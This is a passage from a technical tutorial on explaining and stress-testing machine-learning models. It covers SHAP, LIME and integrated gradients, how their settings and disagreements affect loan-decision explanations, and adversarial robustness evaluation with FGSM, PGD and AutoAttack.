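TreeSHAP works only for models built from decision trees, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, but it is exact and much faster. A decision tree sends each applicant down a series of branches, based on tests such as whether debt is above €10,000, to a leaf that holds a score. TreeSHAP follows these branches and keeps track of many combinations of features at once. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that its running time grows with *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves and *D* the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, *TLD*² is 400,000, while a model with 25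 features has more than 33 million combinations of features.

TreeSHAP has two versions. The interventional version fills in unknown features from background data, as KernelSHAP does. The path-dependent version needs no background data. When it reaches a branch on an unknown feature, it follows both sides and weights them by how many training records went each way. If 70% of the training applicants who reached the branch had debts below €10,000, that side gets 70% of the weight.

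The survey by Chen and colleagues classifies the path-dependent version as an approximate conditional method, but the approximation can be very poor. In the postcode example, a tree would branch only on postcode, so knowing the attribute would never affect which branch to follow. Path-dependent TreeSHAP would therefore give postcode 0.5 and the attribute 0, as the interventional version does, whereas a true conditional calculation gives each 0.25. An auditor who used the path-dependent version to search for substitutes for a protected attribute would not detect that postcode is a perfect one.

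### How LIME fits a local model

LIME fits its simple model, usually a linear equation, to altered copies of the applicant's record. It runs the original model on each copy and gives the closest copies the most weight. The equation's coefficients are the attribution. Lundberg and Lee write the aim as choosing the simple model *g* that minimises:

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

*L* measures how far *g* is from the original model *f* on the altered copies, π is the set of closeness weights, and Ω penalizes complexity to keep the equation short enough to read.

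Someone has to decide which copies count as close to the original input, and that choice can change LIME's coefficients. Suppose a model's score is 0.80 for debts up to €10,000, falls steadily to 0.55 at €15,000, and stays there. An applicant owes €18,000. If LIME uses copies with debts between €16,000 and €20,000, they all score 0.55, so debt gets a coefficient of zero. If it uses copies with debts from zero to €36,000, the coefficient is negative.

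Shapley values instead compare her with the background data. If half of the people in that data owe less than €10,000 and the rest owe more than €15,000, their average score is 0.675, so debt gets a value of 0.55 − 0.675 = −0.125. This value correctly shows that her debt lowers her score relative to other people's. The narrow LIME result is also correct, because paying off €1,000 wouldn't help her.

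LIME's usual weights are heuristic, as Lundberg and Lee point out, so its contributions need not add up to the model's score. KernelSHAP is essentially LIME with weights that depend on how many features a combination keeps rather than on how similar the values are.

### How integrated gradients follows a path

Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks, available in libraries such as Captum. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Like the narrow version of LIME, the gradient alone misses the effect of debt at €18,000, where it is zero. Integrated gradients therefore adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the applicant's record. Starting from no debt, they are zero up to €10,000, then −0.05 per €1,000 for the next €5,000, then zero again. The total is −0.25, which equals the change in output from 0.80 at the baseline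 to 0.55 for the applicant.

For feature *i*, input *x* and baseline *x*′, the formula is:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the record moves from the baseline to the real input. The integral is the average gradient for feature *i* along this path, and the formula multiplies it by the total change in that feature. The contributions of all the features add up to the model's output for the real input minus its output for the baseline.

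Sarpong and Commey work through a model that multiplies two features, *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, for an input of (1, 1). The gradient for *x*₁ equals *x*₂. From a baseline of (0, 0), *x*₂ rises from 0 to 1 along the line to the input and averages 0.5, so *x*₁ gets 0.5, and by symmetry so does *x*₂. From a baseline of (1, 0), with the same model and input, *x*₁ gets 0 because it doesn't change, and *x*₂ gets 1.

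Software approximates the integral in steps, typically between 20 and 300. With five steps, each using the gradient at its starting point, the gradients for *x*₁ in this example are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They average 0.4, so the two contributions add up to 0.8 instead of 1. A tester can tell from this shortfall that the calculation needs more steps.

Many implementations use zero as the baseline for every feature, which can be meaningless. The survey by Chen and colleagues illustrates this with a linear model that includes gender. With a zero baseline, a man's gender contributes nothing if men are coded as 0, but it contributes −10 if men are coded as 1 and the model is adjusted to make the same predictions. In images, zero usually means black, so black pixels can't receive any attribution even when the model recognised a dark shape.

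A common alternative to a zero baseline is the average. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on simulated data in which one feature averaged 2 and added its full value to the outcome. In a perfect model, that feature's average contribution would be 2 against a zero baseline and 0 against an average baseline. The zero baseline measures what the feature adds in total, while the average baseline measures what it adds compared with a typical case. For categories, an average can be as artificial as zero. Averaging applicants recorded as male or female, for example, gives a value between the two that matches no applicant's record. A variant called GradientSHAP averages over many real records instead of using a single baseline.

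### The settings behind the numbers

Users make several of these choices without noticing, because the library fills them in. The table shows SHAP's current defaults.

| Setting | Default in SHAP |
|---|---|
| TreeSHAP version | Interventional if the user supplies background data, otherwise path-dependent |
| Background data for tables | At most 100 rows, sampled from whatever the user supplies |
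| Output scale for trees | The model's raw output: log-odds for XGBoost, probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests |
| Combinations sampled by KernelSHAP | 2,048 plus twice the number of features |
| Features selected by KernelSHAP | The top 10 |

As the first row shows, leaving out one optional input changes the method. Other libraries have different defaults. The Python library shapiq, which also measures interactions between features, uses the path-dependent version by default. The R package kernelshap defaults to 200 background rows and an exact calculation for up to eight features, according to its manual page, *Kernel SHAP*.

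#### Background data

The choice of background data can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to the score for every €1,000 of income, and a refused applicant earns €30,000. If the background data include all applicants, whose average income is €28,000, her income contributes +0.02. If they include only approved applicants, whose average is €36,000, it contributes −0.06. The lender would list income as a reason for refusal only in the second case. A comparison with approved applicants seems more useful to her, since she wants to know why she wasn't approved.

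The number of rows in the background set also matters, and SHAP's documentation for trees recommends 100 to 1,000. Before version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, the library could cut a larger set down to 100 rows without telling the user. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), it now logs a message when it does this.

#### Output scale

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. Many models add up evidence on this scale and convert the total to a probability at the end. A contribution of +1 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. Only the first increase would move an applicant above the lender's threshold of 0.6 and change the decision.

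A reviewer who compares an XGBoost model with a random forest may therefore be comparing numbers in different units. To turn log-odds contributions into a probability, she must add them to the reference value and convert the total, because converting each contribution separately gives the wrong answer. Only the interventional version of SHAP can explain a tree model's probabilities directly.

#### Encoded features

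Many models can't take a category such as "north" as input, so the lender might replace region with five columns, one for each region, each containing 0 or 1. An attribution then has five numbers for region. If each is −0.03 and income has −0.10, income looks like the most important feature, although region as a whole contributed −0.15. Alibi, a toolkit from Seldon, can combine the attributions for such columns into one value.

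Adding up the columns' attributions afterwards corrects the ranking but not the calculation. When an interventional method keeps the applicant's "north" column and takes the "south" column from someone else's record, it can create a record of a person who lives in both regions. To prevent this, the software has to switch all five columns together. SHAP also has an option that groups correlated features before dividing the attribution, which produces Owen values, a related measure.

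#### Samples and selected features

By default, KernelSHAP takes enough samples to cover every combination of features when a model has 11 or fewer. With 25 features, it covers 2,098 of more than 33 million combinations. A tester can repeat the calculation several times to see how much the attributions change.

The limit of ten features is easier to overlook. SHAP made it the default in version 0.47, in March 2025. With 25 features, at least 15 now get an attribution of zero unless the user changes the setting. An auditor who sees a zero for a protected attribute might conclude that the model ignores it, when the attribute may only have ranked eleventh. Repeating an old analysis with a newer version can also give different attributions for the same model. The lender should therefore record the library version with each result, along with the background data, output scale and other settings.

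### From one decision to the whole model

Everything so far explains a single score. To describe the whole model, testers calculate attributions for many applicants and combine them. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) takes this approach, using exact explanations of individual cases.

Averaging a feature's attributions doesn't measure its overall importance, because positive and negative contributions cancel. In the postcode example, interventional attributions are +0.5 for half the applicants and −0.5 for the other half, so postcode's average is zero even though it determines every score. Testers usually average the absolute values instead, which gives 0.5.

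Average attribution sizes can still hide effects on small groups. Suppose a county court judgment lowers the score by 0.40 for the 1% of applicants who have one and has no effect on anyone else. Its average attribution size is 0.004, so it would rank below a feature that moves every score by 0.01, even though it probably decides the outcome for that 1%. A plot of every applicant's attributions or a list of the largest ones for each feature would reveal this.

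Averages within groups are more informative for a fairness audit. Each applicant's contributions add up to their score minus a reference value that is the same for everyone, so the gap between two groups' average scores equals the sum of the gaps in their average contributions. Suppose women score 0.04 lower than men on average. The lender might find that income contributes −0.05 to this difference, debt −0.01 and missed payments +0.02. It could then examine whether income predicts repayment equally well for women and men. The breakdown applies to average scores but not to approval rates, which also depend on how many people score close to the threshold.

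A large average contribution also doesn't mean that a feature improves the model. Postcode could change scores a lot while making them less accurate. Sarpong and Commey describe SAGE, a method that uses the Shapley formula to divide a model's predictive performance, instead of its output, among its features. If postcode contributes a lot to the scores but almost nothing to performance, the lender has good reason to try a model without it.

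## Judging whether an attribution can be relied on

SHAP might rank missed payments as the main reason for refusing a loan, while LIME ranks income first. The lender has to send the applicant one set of reasons, so it needs to know whether one of the rankings is wrong or the two methods measure different things.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all ignored differences in the raw numbers, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are on different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered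 the score. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers turned these concerns into six measures, four of which compare the top features in two explanations. Suppose the lender looks at the top four for one applicant, with the sign of each contribution:

| Rank | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (−) | Missed payments (−) |
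| 2 | Income (−) | Income (+) |
| 3 | Debt (−) | Years in job (+) |
| 4 | Years in job (+) | Age (−) |

Three of the four features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Two have the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.5, and two have the same sign, so sign agreement is also 0.5. Only missed payments has both the same position and the same sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. The other two measures compare how the two methods order any chosen set of features. Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

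Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and Gradient × Input (which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value). They used data on 4,937 COMPAS defendants, 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on the German loans, which have 20 features to COMPAS's seven, and rank agreement on news articles was mostly below 0.1. But on photographs divided into a few large regions, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Sampling noise explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers ran each method until its results settled.

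They also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input 7.0%. About a third of the reasons given concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third cited a match with the participant's own intuition. Intuition is a poor way to choose, because people will tend to reject an explanation that correctly reveals a surprising fault in the model. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to decide, and 14% measured how well each explanation fitted the model. The paper's figure of 86% without a principled method therefore represents 12 people.

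### When disagreement means something is wrong

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey reply that many of these methods compute different quantities, so nobody should expect them to match. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to the score for every €1,000 of income, and an applicant earns exactly the average. The gradient for income is 0.01 and the SHAP value is zero. Both are correct. Earning more would raise her score, but her current income doesn't explain why her score differs from the average.

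The 2022 results fit this reply. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did Gradient × Input and integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other. Koenen and Wright tested the idea on simulated data in which they knew every feature's true effect. After they standardised the inputs, most methods' attributions rose and fell with the true effects, but plain gradients did not. They concluded that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods.

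That conclusion offers limited reassurance because Koenen and Wright measured correlation, which is unaffected by a constant shift in a feature's attributions. Such a shift can change the sign and rank of the feature's attribution for a particular applicant. Their simulations also had no correlated features or interactions. The lender still has to decide which comparison the applicant needs before choosing a list.

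Sarpong and Commey also go slightly too far when they conclude that disagreement under different settings comes from the settings and not the model. For the applicant who owed €18,000, LIME and the Shapley value disagreed about debt partly because the model's score stops falling once debt reaches €15,000. If the score had kept falling steadily, the narrow LIME fit would not have given debt a coefficient of zero.

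Their procedure for investigating a disagreement is sensible:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as a probability, and define the features in the same way.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three steps don't explain the difference.

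They also propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions, and illustrate it with a credit-risk model:

| What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Gradient-boosted trees; one applicant's probability of default |
| Definition of a feature, and any changes made for display | The dataset's 14 columns |
| Baseline | 1,000 training records |
| Value function or perturbations | Interventional |
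| Path, or choice of feature combinations | Exact TreeSHAP |
| Mathematical properties | Contributions add up to the difference from the baseline, among others |
| Approximation error and random seeds | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Randomisation test | Passed, with similarity below 0.1 to attributions from a randomised model |
| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known weaknesses | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

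Attributions can be used to predict how much a model's output will change when its inputs are altered. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes. The square root of 0.012 is about 0.11, so the predictions are typically wrong by about 11 percentage points of default probability, which could easily decide a loan. The example also omits the stability measure that the checklist requires. A completed checklist lets a reviewer find such problems but doesn't mean the attributions are good enough.

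### How age and race are recorded

The checklist's second item matters because ordinary choices about how to record a feature can change its apparent importance. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used census data on 46,144 people in Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000. They recorded age in years or in bands, and trained a new model for each version.

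When age was grouped into five or ten bands, it moved by as many as 20 places in some people's SHAP rankings. Where it had been the most important feature, it frequently fell by three to five places. The data had only eight features, so a ranking in which age moved 20 places must count each category of a feature such as occupation separately. The shift of three to five places is probably the better guide to what a user would notice.

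Grouping a feature's values into bands can raise the feature's importance for one person and lower it for another. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.002 to the score for each year of age, and applicants' ages are spread evenly between 25 and 65. Relative to the average age of 45, age contributes −0.04 to a 25-year-old's score and −0.002 to a 44-year-old's. If the lender replaces age with two bands, under 45 and 45 or over, and the new model gives each band its average score, age contributes −0.02 for both applicants.

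Race showed a similar effect. The researchers began with four categories (White, Black, Asian and Other), then kept each one in turn and merged the other three. Race's average SHAP value fell in all four cases. When they kept only the Asian category separate, race was the top feature for far fewer people, but for those few its average SHAP value was higher than before.

Some of these changes are real, because each model was trained on different inputs. A model given only broad age bands can't treat a 25-year-old and a 44-year-old differently. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SHAP described any of the models wrongly. But a reviewer can't compare age's importance in two models without knowing how each model's data recorded age. An organisation can also produce misleading attributions on purpose, so an auditor shouldn't rely only on those it supplies.

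### What attributions cannot guarantee

People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. They prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

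Suppose three models use income as their only input. In the background data, half the people earn €20,000 and half earn €60,000. An applicant earns €30,000.

| | Score at €20,000 | Score at €30,000 | Score at €60,000 | Her SHAP value | If she earned slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | Score rises |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | Score falls |
| Model 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No change |

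Her SHAP value is her score minus the background average, which is 0.5 for all three models. The SHAP value is also the same for all three, so nobody could use it to tell her whether a pay rise would help. If all three scores at €60,000 were 0.2 lower and nothing changed near €30,000, her SHAP value would be 0.1 under every model, and she still couldn't use it to tell the models apart.

The theorem covers methods with two properties, which both SHAP and integrated gradients have:

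- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the output minus the average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate effects of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

It also has two conditions. The feature must be able to vary over a range around the applicant's value, with some of the baseline data outside that range. The set of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

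Suppose a user then tries to decide between two possible behaviours near the applicant, such as a rising score and a falling one, from the attribution alone. For any decision rule:

True positive rate + true negative rate ≤ 1

Both rates are the worst case over all the models the user is trying to distinguish. A coin toss reaches the limit, with 0.5 for each rate. The proof generalises the table by showing that, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, one can build a model that has both by adjusting its scores for inputs far from the applicant.

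The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in a flexible class, but a user who knows more, for instance that the model is linear, may still be able to draw useful inferences. It concerns what a user can learn from one method's output, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that methods must disagree.

Bilodeau and his co-authors also tested whether the failures the theorem allows occur in real models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approval, and changed each feature by up to 10% of its range. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing, both at predicting the direction in which the model's output would change and at finding the features that mattered most. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method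 performed about as well as guessing.

They propose changing the feature and running the model again instead. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90% probability, whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For a single feature, the same formula gives five runs. The calculation assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, which decision trees don't have because their scores jump at branch points. But a tree's score changes only at those points, so the lender can test one value between each neighbouring pair and find every score the applicant could get by changing that feature alone.

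### Tests of an attribution

#### Repeated runs

The easiest test is to repeat the calculation with a different random seed. Whang and Stoyanovich (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found substantial differences between SHAP runs on the same model and input, even for predictions the model made with high confidence. Features still changed rank between runs when the sampling was improved. Replacing the background data with a few cluster averages made the runs more consistent, but the results could differ from those based on the full data.

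Small errors can change a ranking. If income averages −0.050 and debt −0.047 over many runs, and each varies with a standard deviation of 0.004, debt will rank higher in about 30% of runs. The lender should then report the two as tied. But repeating the calculation won't reveal an error that is the same in every run. Exact TreeSHAP, for example, gives the same answer every time, even if its baseline is unsuitable.

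#### Randomising the model

If replacing a model's learned weights with random ones leaves an attribution unchanged, the attribution can't be describing what the model learned. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) randomized an image classifier's weights one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. Several methods that alter how gradients pass back through the network, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same picture after the higher layers were randomized.

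Tree models don't have such layers, but a tester can retrain them on shuffled outcomes and see whether the attributions change. Passing either test is only a minimum requirement, because a method can depend on the model and still attribute a prediction to the wrong feature.

#### Removing features

A tester can also replace the highest-ranked features with reference values and check whether the score moves more than it does for randomly chosen features. This detects a ranking that has little to do with the model's behaviour. But the replacements can create impossible applicants, as in the interventional calculation, and the score may move partly for that reason.

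Remove-and-retrain, which Sarpong and Commey describe, avoids this by training a new model without the top features. If its accuracy falls no further than after removing random features, the ranking is suspect. This test can be wrong when features are correlated. If two columns contain the same information and the original model used only one, removing that column won't reduce the new model's accuracy, even though the attribution was right. Retraining for every comparison also takes a lot of compute.

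#### Planting a known cause

A tester who builds a fault into a model knows what the attribution should show. Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on images they had built so that every bird appeared against sky and every dog against bamboo. When given backgrounds with no animal in them, the classifier chose the animal paired with that background 97% of the time, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background.

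The attribution methods did highlight the background, scoring between 0.78 and 0.98 against the expected picture on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. These scores are inflated because the researchers built the expected picture partly from each method's own attribution for the background alone. Against a simpler picture that put all the weight on the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70.

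The lender could run a similar test by adding a meaningless column that matches repayment in the training data. It should first shuffle the column to confirm that the model relies on it, then check whether the attributions rank it near the top. If they do, the method can find a fault of that kind, but it might still miss one that involves several columns or only a few applicants.

### Attributions as evidence of fairness

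A lender might show a regulator that gender's SHAP value was zero for a woman it refused, and argue that her gender made no difference. Suppose its model uses only gender and type of employment contract, half the applicants are women, and 20% of each gender have temporary contracts.

| | Temporary contract | Permanent contract |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's score | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Man's score | 0.6 | 0.5 |

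The applicant is a woman with a temporary contract. If gender comes first in the Shapley calculation, it raises her score from the overall average of 0.62 to the women's average of 0.72. If her contract comes first, gender lowers her score from 0.50 to 0.40. These two effects average out, so gender's Shapley value is zero, even though a man with the same contract would score 0.6 and get the loan at the lender's threshold.

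Changing the gender field and rerunning the model would reveal this, as would the average size of gender's attribution across all applicants, which is 0.10. But even if gender had no effect on any score, another feature could act as a proxy for it, as postcode did for the protected attribute in the earlier example. The lender therefore still has to compare approval and error rates between groups.

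A large attribution for gender doesn't prove unfairness either. If, among borrowers with two missed payments, women repay more often than men, a model that ignores gender will underestimate how likely those women are to repay. Whether the lender may legally use gender is a separate question.

### Finding faults in models and data

Attributions are more useful for finding faults, because a developer can check a suspicious result against the data. One common fault is a data leak, in which a feature contains information that won't be available when the model makes real decisions. Suppose the lender's training data include the number of calls from its collections department. Staff make those calls only after a borrower falls behind, so the column predicts default very well in old records but is always zero for new applicants.

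A list of attributions would probably put this column at the top, and anyone who knew the business would see the problem. The developer can confirm the problem by checking when staff fill in the column, then retraining the model without it. If accuracy on the test data falls from 95% to 75%, the lower figure is more realistic. The attribution doesn't have to be exact, because a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to check.

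Other faults barely change attributions. Adebayo and colleagues mislabelled 10% of their training images and compared the attributions for those images with attributions from a model trained on the correct labels. Similarity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer could not have used the attributions to find the mislabelled images.

People may also fail to act on what an attribution shows. The same researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers and rate each model's readiness for sale from 1 to 5. The testers rejected models that made obviously wrong predictions, mostly because of the predictions themselves. When a model relied on the background, most testers noticed that the attributions highlighted the wrong part of the image, but the median rating was still 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, and some testers recommended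 selling the model. A lender that uses attributions to find faults should therefore decide in advance who will investigate a suspicious feature and what would stop the release.

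## Measuring adversarial robustness

A robustness test estimates how often applicants could get approved by altering their answers. The result depends on what the tester assumes applicants know and can change, so a claim that a model is "85% robust" means little without those assumptions.

### Stating a threat model

Suppose the lender has a second model that flags applications as suspected fraud. The threat model for it has to cover four things:

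- **Goal.** The attacker wants a fraudulent application to pass as genuine. In other settings, any wrong answer will do.
- **Knowledge.** A "white-box" attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. A "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and see the scores or decisions.
- **Permitted change.** The attacker can alter the application but not the training data or the model.
- **Distance measure and budget.** These define the size of a change and the largest size allowed.

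Testers usually assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters, though few fraudsters know those of a lender's model. If no permitted change to an input can fool the model, the attacker's knowledge doesn't matter. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) give their attacker the parameters, the gradients and full details of the defence.

Four distance measures are common. The last column shows the value of each for a change that raises one feature by 0.1, lowers another by 0.1 and leaves a third unchanged.

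| Measure | What it counts | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | The largest change to any one feature | 0.1 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance | 0.14 |
| L1 | The sum of all changes, ignoring signs | 0.2 |
| L0 | The number of features changed | 2 |

Budgets under different distance measures aren't interchangeable. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, RobustBench uses an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, and a separate L2 budget of 0.5. Each image has 3,072 colour values, and changing them all by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

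Croce and colleagues keep perturbations small enough that the correct label should stay the same. The lender needs a similar limit on which changes count as attacks. An applicant who overstates her income is no more likely to repay, so the model should still refuse her. But if she pays off a debt, a higher score may be correct, and the lender shouldn't count that as a successful attack.

### Why random noise is no substitute for an attack

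Suppose the fraud model is linear, gives three features weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and flags any application that scores above zero. A fraudulent application scores 0.3, and the attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1. Lowering the first feature by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.2, raising the second by 0.1 reduces it by 0.1, and lowering the third by 0.1 reduces it by 0.05. Together, these changes reduce the score by 0.35 to −0.05, so the application passes.

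A tester might instead add a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to each feature. The score then drops below zero only if all three changes are close to their worst values. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the distances from those values, the condition is 2*a* + *b* + 0.5*c* < 0.05. The combinations that satisfy it fill a small pyramid:

0.05³ / (6 × 2 × 1 × 0.5) = 0.0000208

The possible combinations of changes fill a cube with a volume of 0.2³, or 0.008, so random noise reverses the decision about 0.26% of the time. A tester who tried 100 random changes would have a 77% chance of finding no failure, even though an attacker could cause one every time.

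The difference between the effects of an attack and random noise grows with the number of features. If a linear model gave each of an image's 3,072 values a weight of 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε could move the score by 3,072ε. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only 32ε, because most of the changes would cancel out.

### Robust accuracy and the curve behind it

For a linear model, the tester can calculate the smallest successful change exactly. Under L∞ it is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.3 / 3.5, or 0.086. Under L1 it is 0.15, because the smallest successful change alters only the feature with the largest weight.

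Suppose the tester finds the smallest successful change for ten applications, with zero for any that the model already gets wrong: 0, 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30. At a budget of 0.1, the usual measures are:

- **Clean accuracy**, the share classified correctly before any attack: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **Robust accuracy**, the same share after the attack: 4 of 10, or 40%.
- **Attack success rate**, the share of correctly classified inputs on which the attack succeeds: 4 of 8, or 50%.

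The last two have different denominators, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate.

Repeating the count at other budgets gives a curve. Robust accuracy here falls from 80% with no attack to 50% at a budget of 0.05, 40% at 0.1 and 10% at 0.2. Two models' curves can cross, so the better model at one budget may be the worse one at another. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved at least five places. Under L∞, only one pair swapped places above the standard budget, so a single figure is less misleading there.

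The choice of distance measure can matter more than the attack budget. In tests, one model trained to resist L∞ attacks had 66.5% accuracy under L∞ attacks at a budget of 8/255 but only 9.1% under L1 attacks at a budget of 12. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

A respectable average can also hide inputs that are very easy to attack. Jung and Szyller gave 1% of a model's training images a wrong label. When the model had learned the wrong label, an attack restored the right one 91.10% of the time, while attacks on ordinary images succeeded 36.82% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers picked images they expected to be easy to flip and aimed the attack at the correct labels.

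### Attacks that follow the gradient

Few models are linear, so testers have to search for a successful change. Most attacks try to increase the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one move:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each feature.
2. Keep only the sign of each gradient.
3. Move every feature by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.
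4. Bring any value outside the valid range back to its limit.

FGSM finds the worst possible change on the linear fraud model, but it can overshoot on a nonlinear one. Suppose that changing one feature by *x* gives a fraud score of 0.3 − 2*x* + 2*x*², and the budget is 1. FGSM changes the feature by the full budget, which leaves the score at 0.3, so the attack fails. A change of 0.25 would have lowered the score to −0.075.

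Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step goes beyond the budget, PGD moves the input back to the nearest permitted point, which is the "projection". Under L∞, each step is:

New input = projection of (current input + step size × sign of the gradient)

PGD can start from the original input or from a random point within the budget. In the example, it reaches the lowest score, −0.2, after two steps of 0.25.

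The user still has to choose PGD's step size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) automates that choice with Auto-PGD (APGD). APGD starts with a step of twice the budget to explore widely, and adds a quarter of the previous move to three-quarters of the new one. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best result hasn't improved since. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

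Croce and Hein also replaced the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient can round to zero when a model is very confident. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) uses the model's raw class scores, called logits:

DLR = −(correct class − best other class) / (highest − third highest)

If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, DLR is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes the model look far more confident but leaves DLR the same.

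The new loss mattered more than the new step rule. Across 43 models, switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%. With either loss, replacing the best fixed-step PGD with APGD lowered the average by less than two percentage points. But DLR needs at least three classes, so the lender can't use it on a model that only approves or refuses.

### The AutoAttack ensemble

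An attack that fails on one model may work on another, so Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack. Each one runs only on the inputs that the earlier attacks failed to break:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a version of DLR that aims at a chosen wrong class, repeated for nine classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, also aimed at nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, with up to 5,000 queries.

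Croce and colleagues demonstrate a shortened version of AutoAttack on 50 images, 46 of which the model classified correctly. APGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of these, and APGD with DLR broke one of the remaining 27. That left 26 of the 50, a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 58% under Foolbox's PGD. The model's official score under the full AutoAttack is 59.53%, which is higher despite the stronger attack because a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 points.

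Whether any of these attacks is strong enough for a particular model needs separate checks.

### Attacks that need only the outputs

Gradient attacks fail where the gradient is zero. In the earlier debt example, the score is flat above €15,000, so a gradient attack leaves debt unchanged for an applicant who owes €18,000. Yet if she declared €13,000, her score would rise from 0.55 to 0.65 and she would get the loan. Gradient attacks also fail against decision trees for the same reason.

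An attacker who can see the model's scores can try changes and keep those that help. Raising each feature of the linear fraud model in turn by 0.01 changes the score by 0.02, −0.01 and 0.005, which reveals all three weights in three extra queries. An image would need thousands of such queries, so Square Attack instead changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

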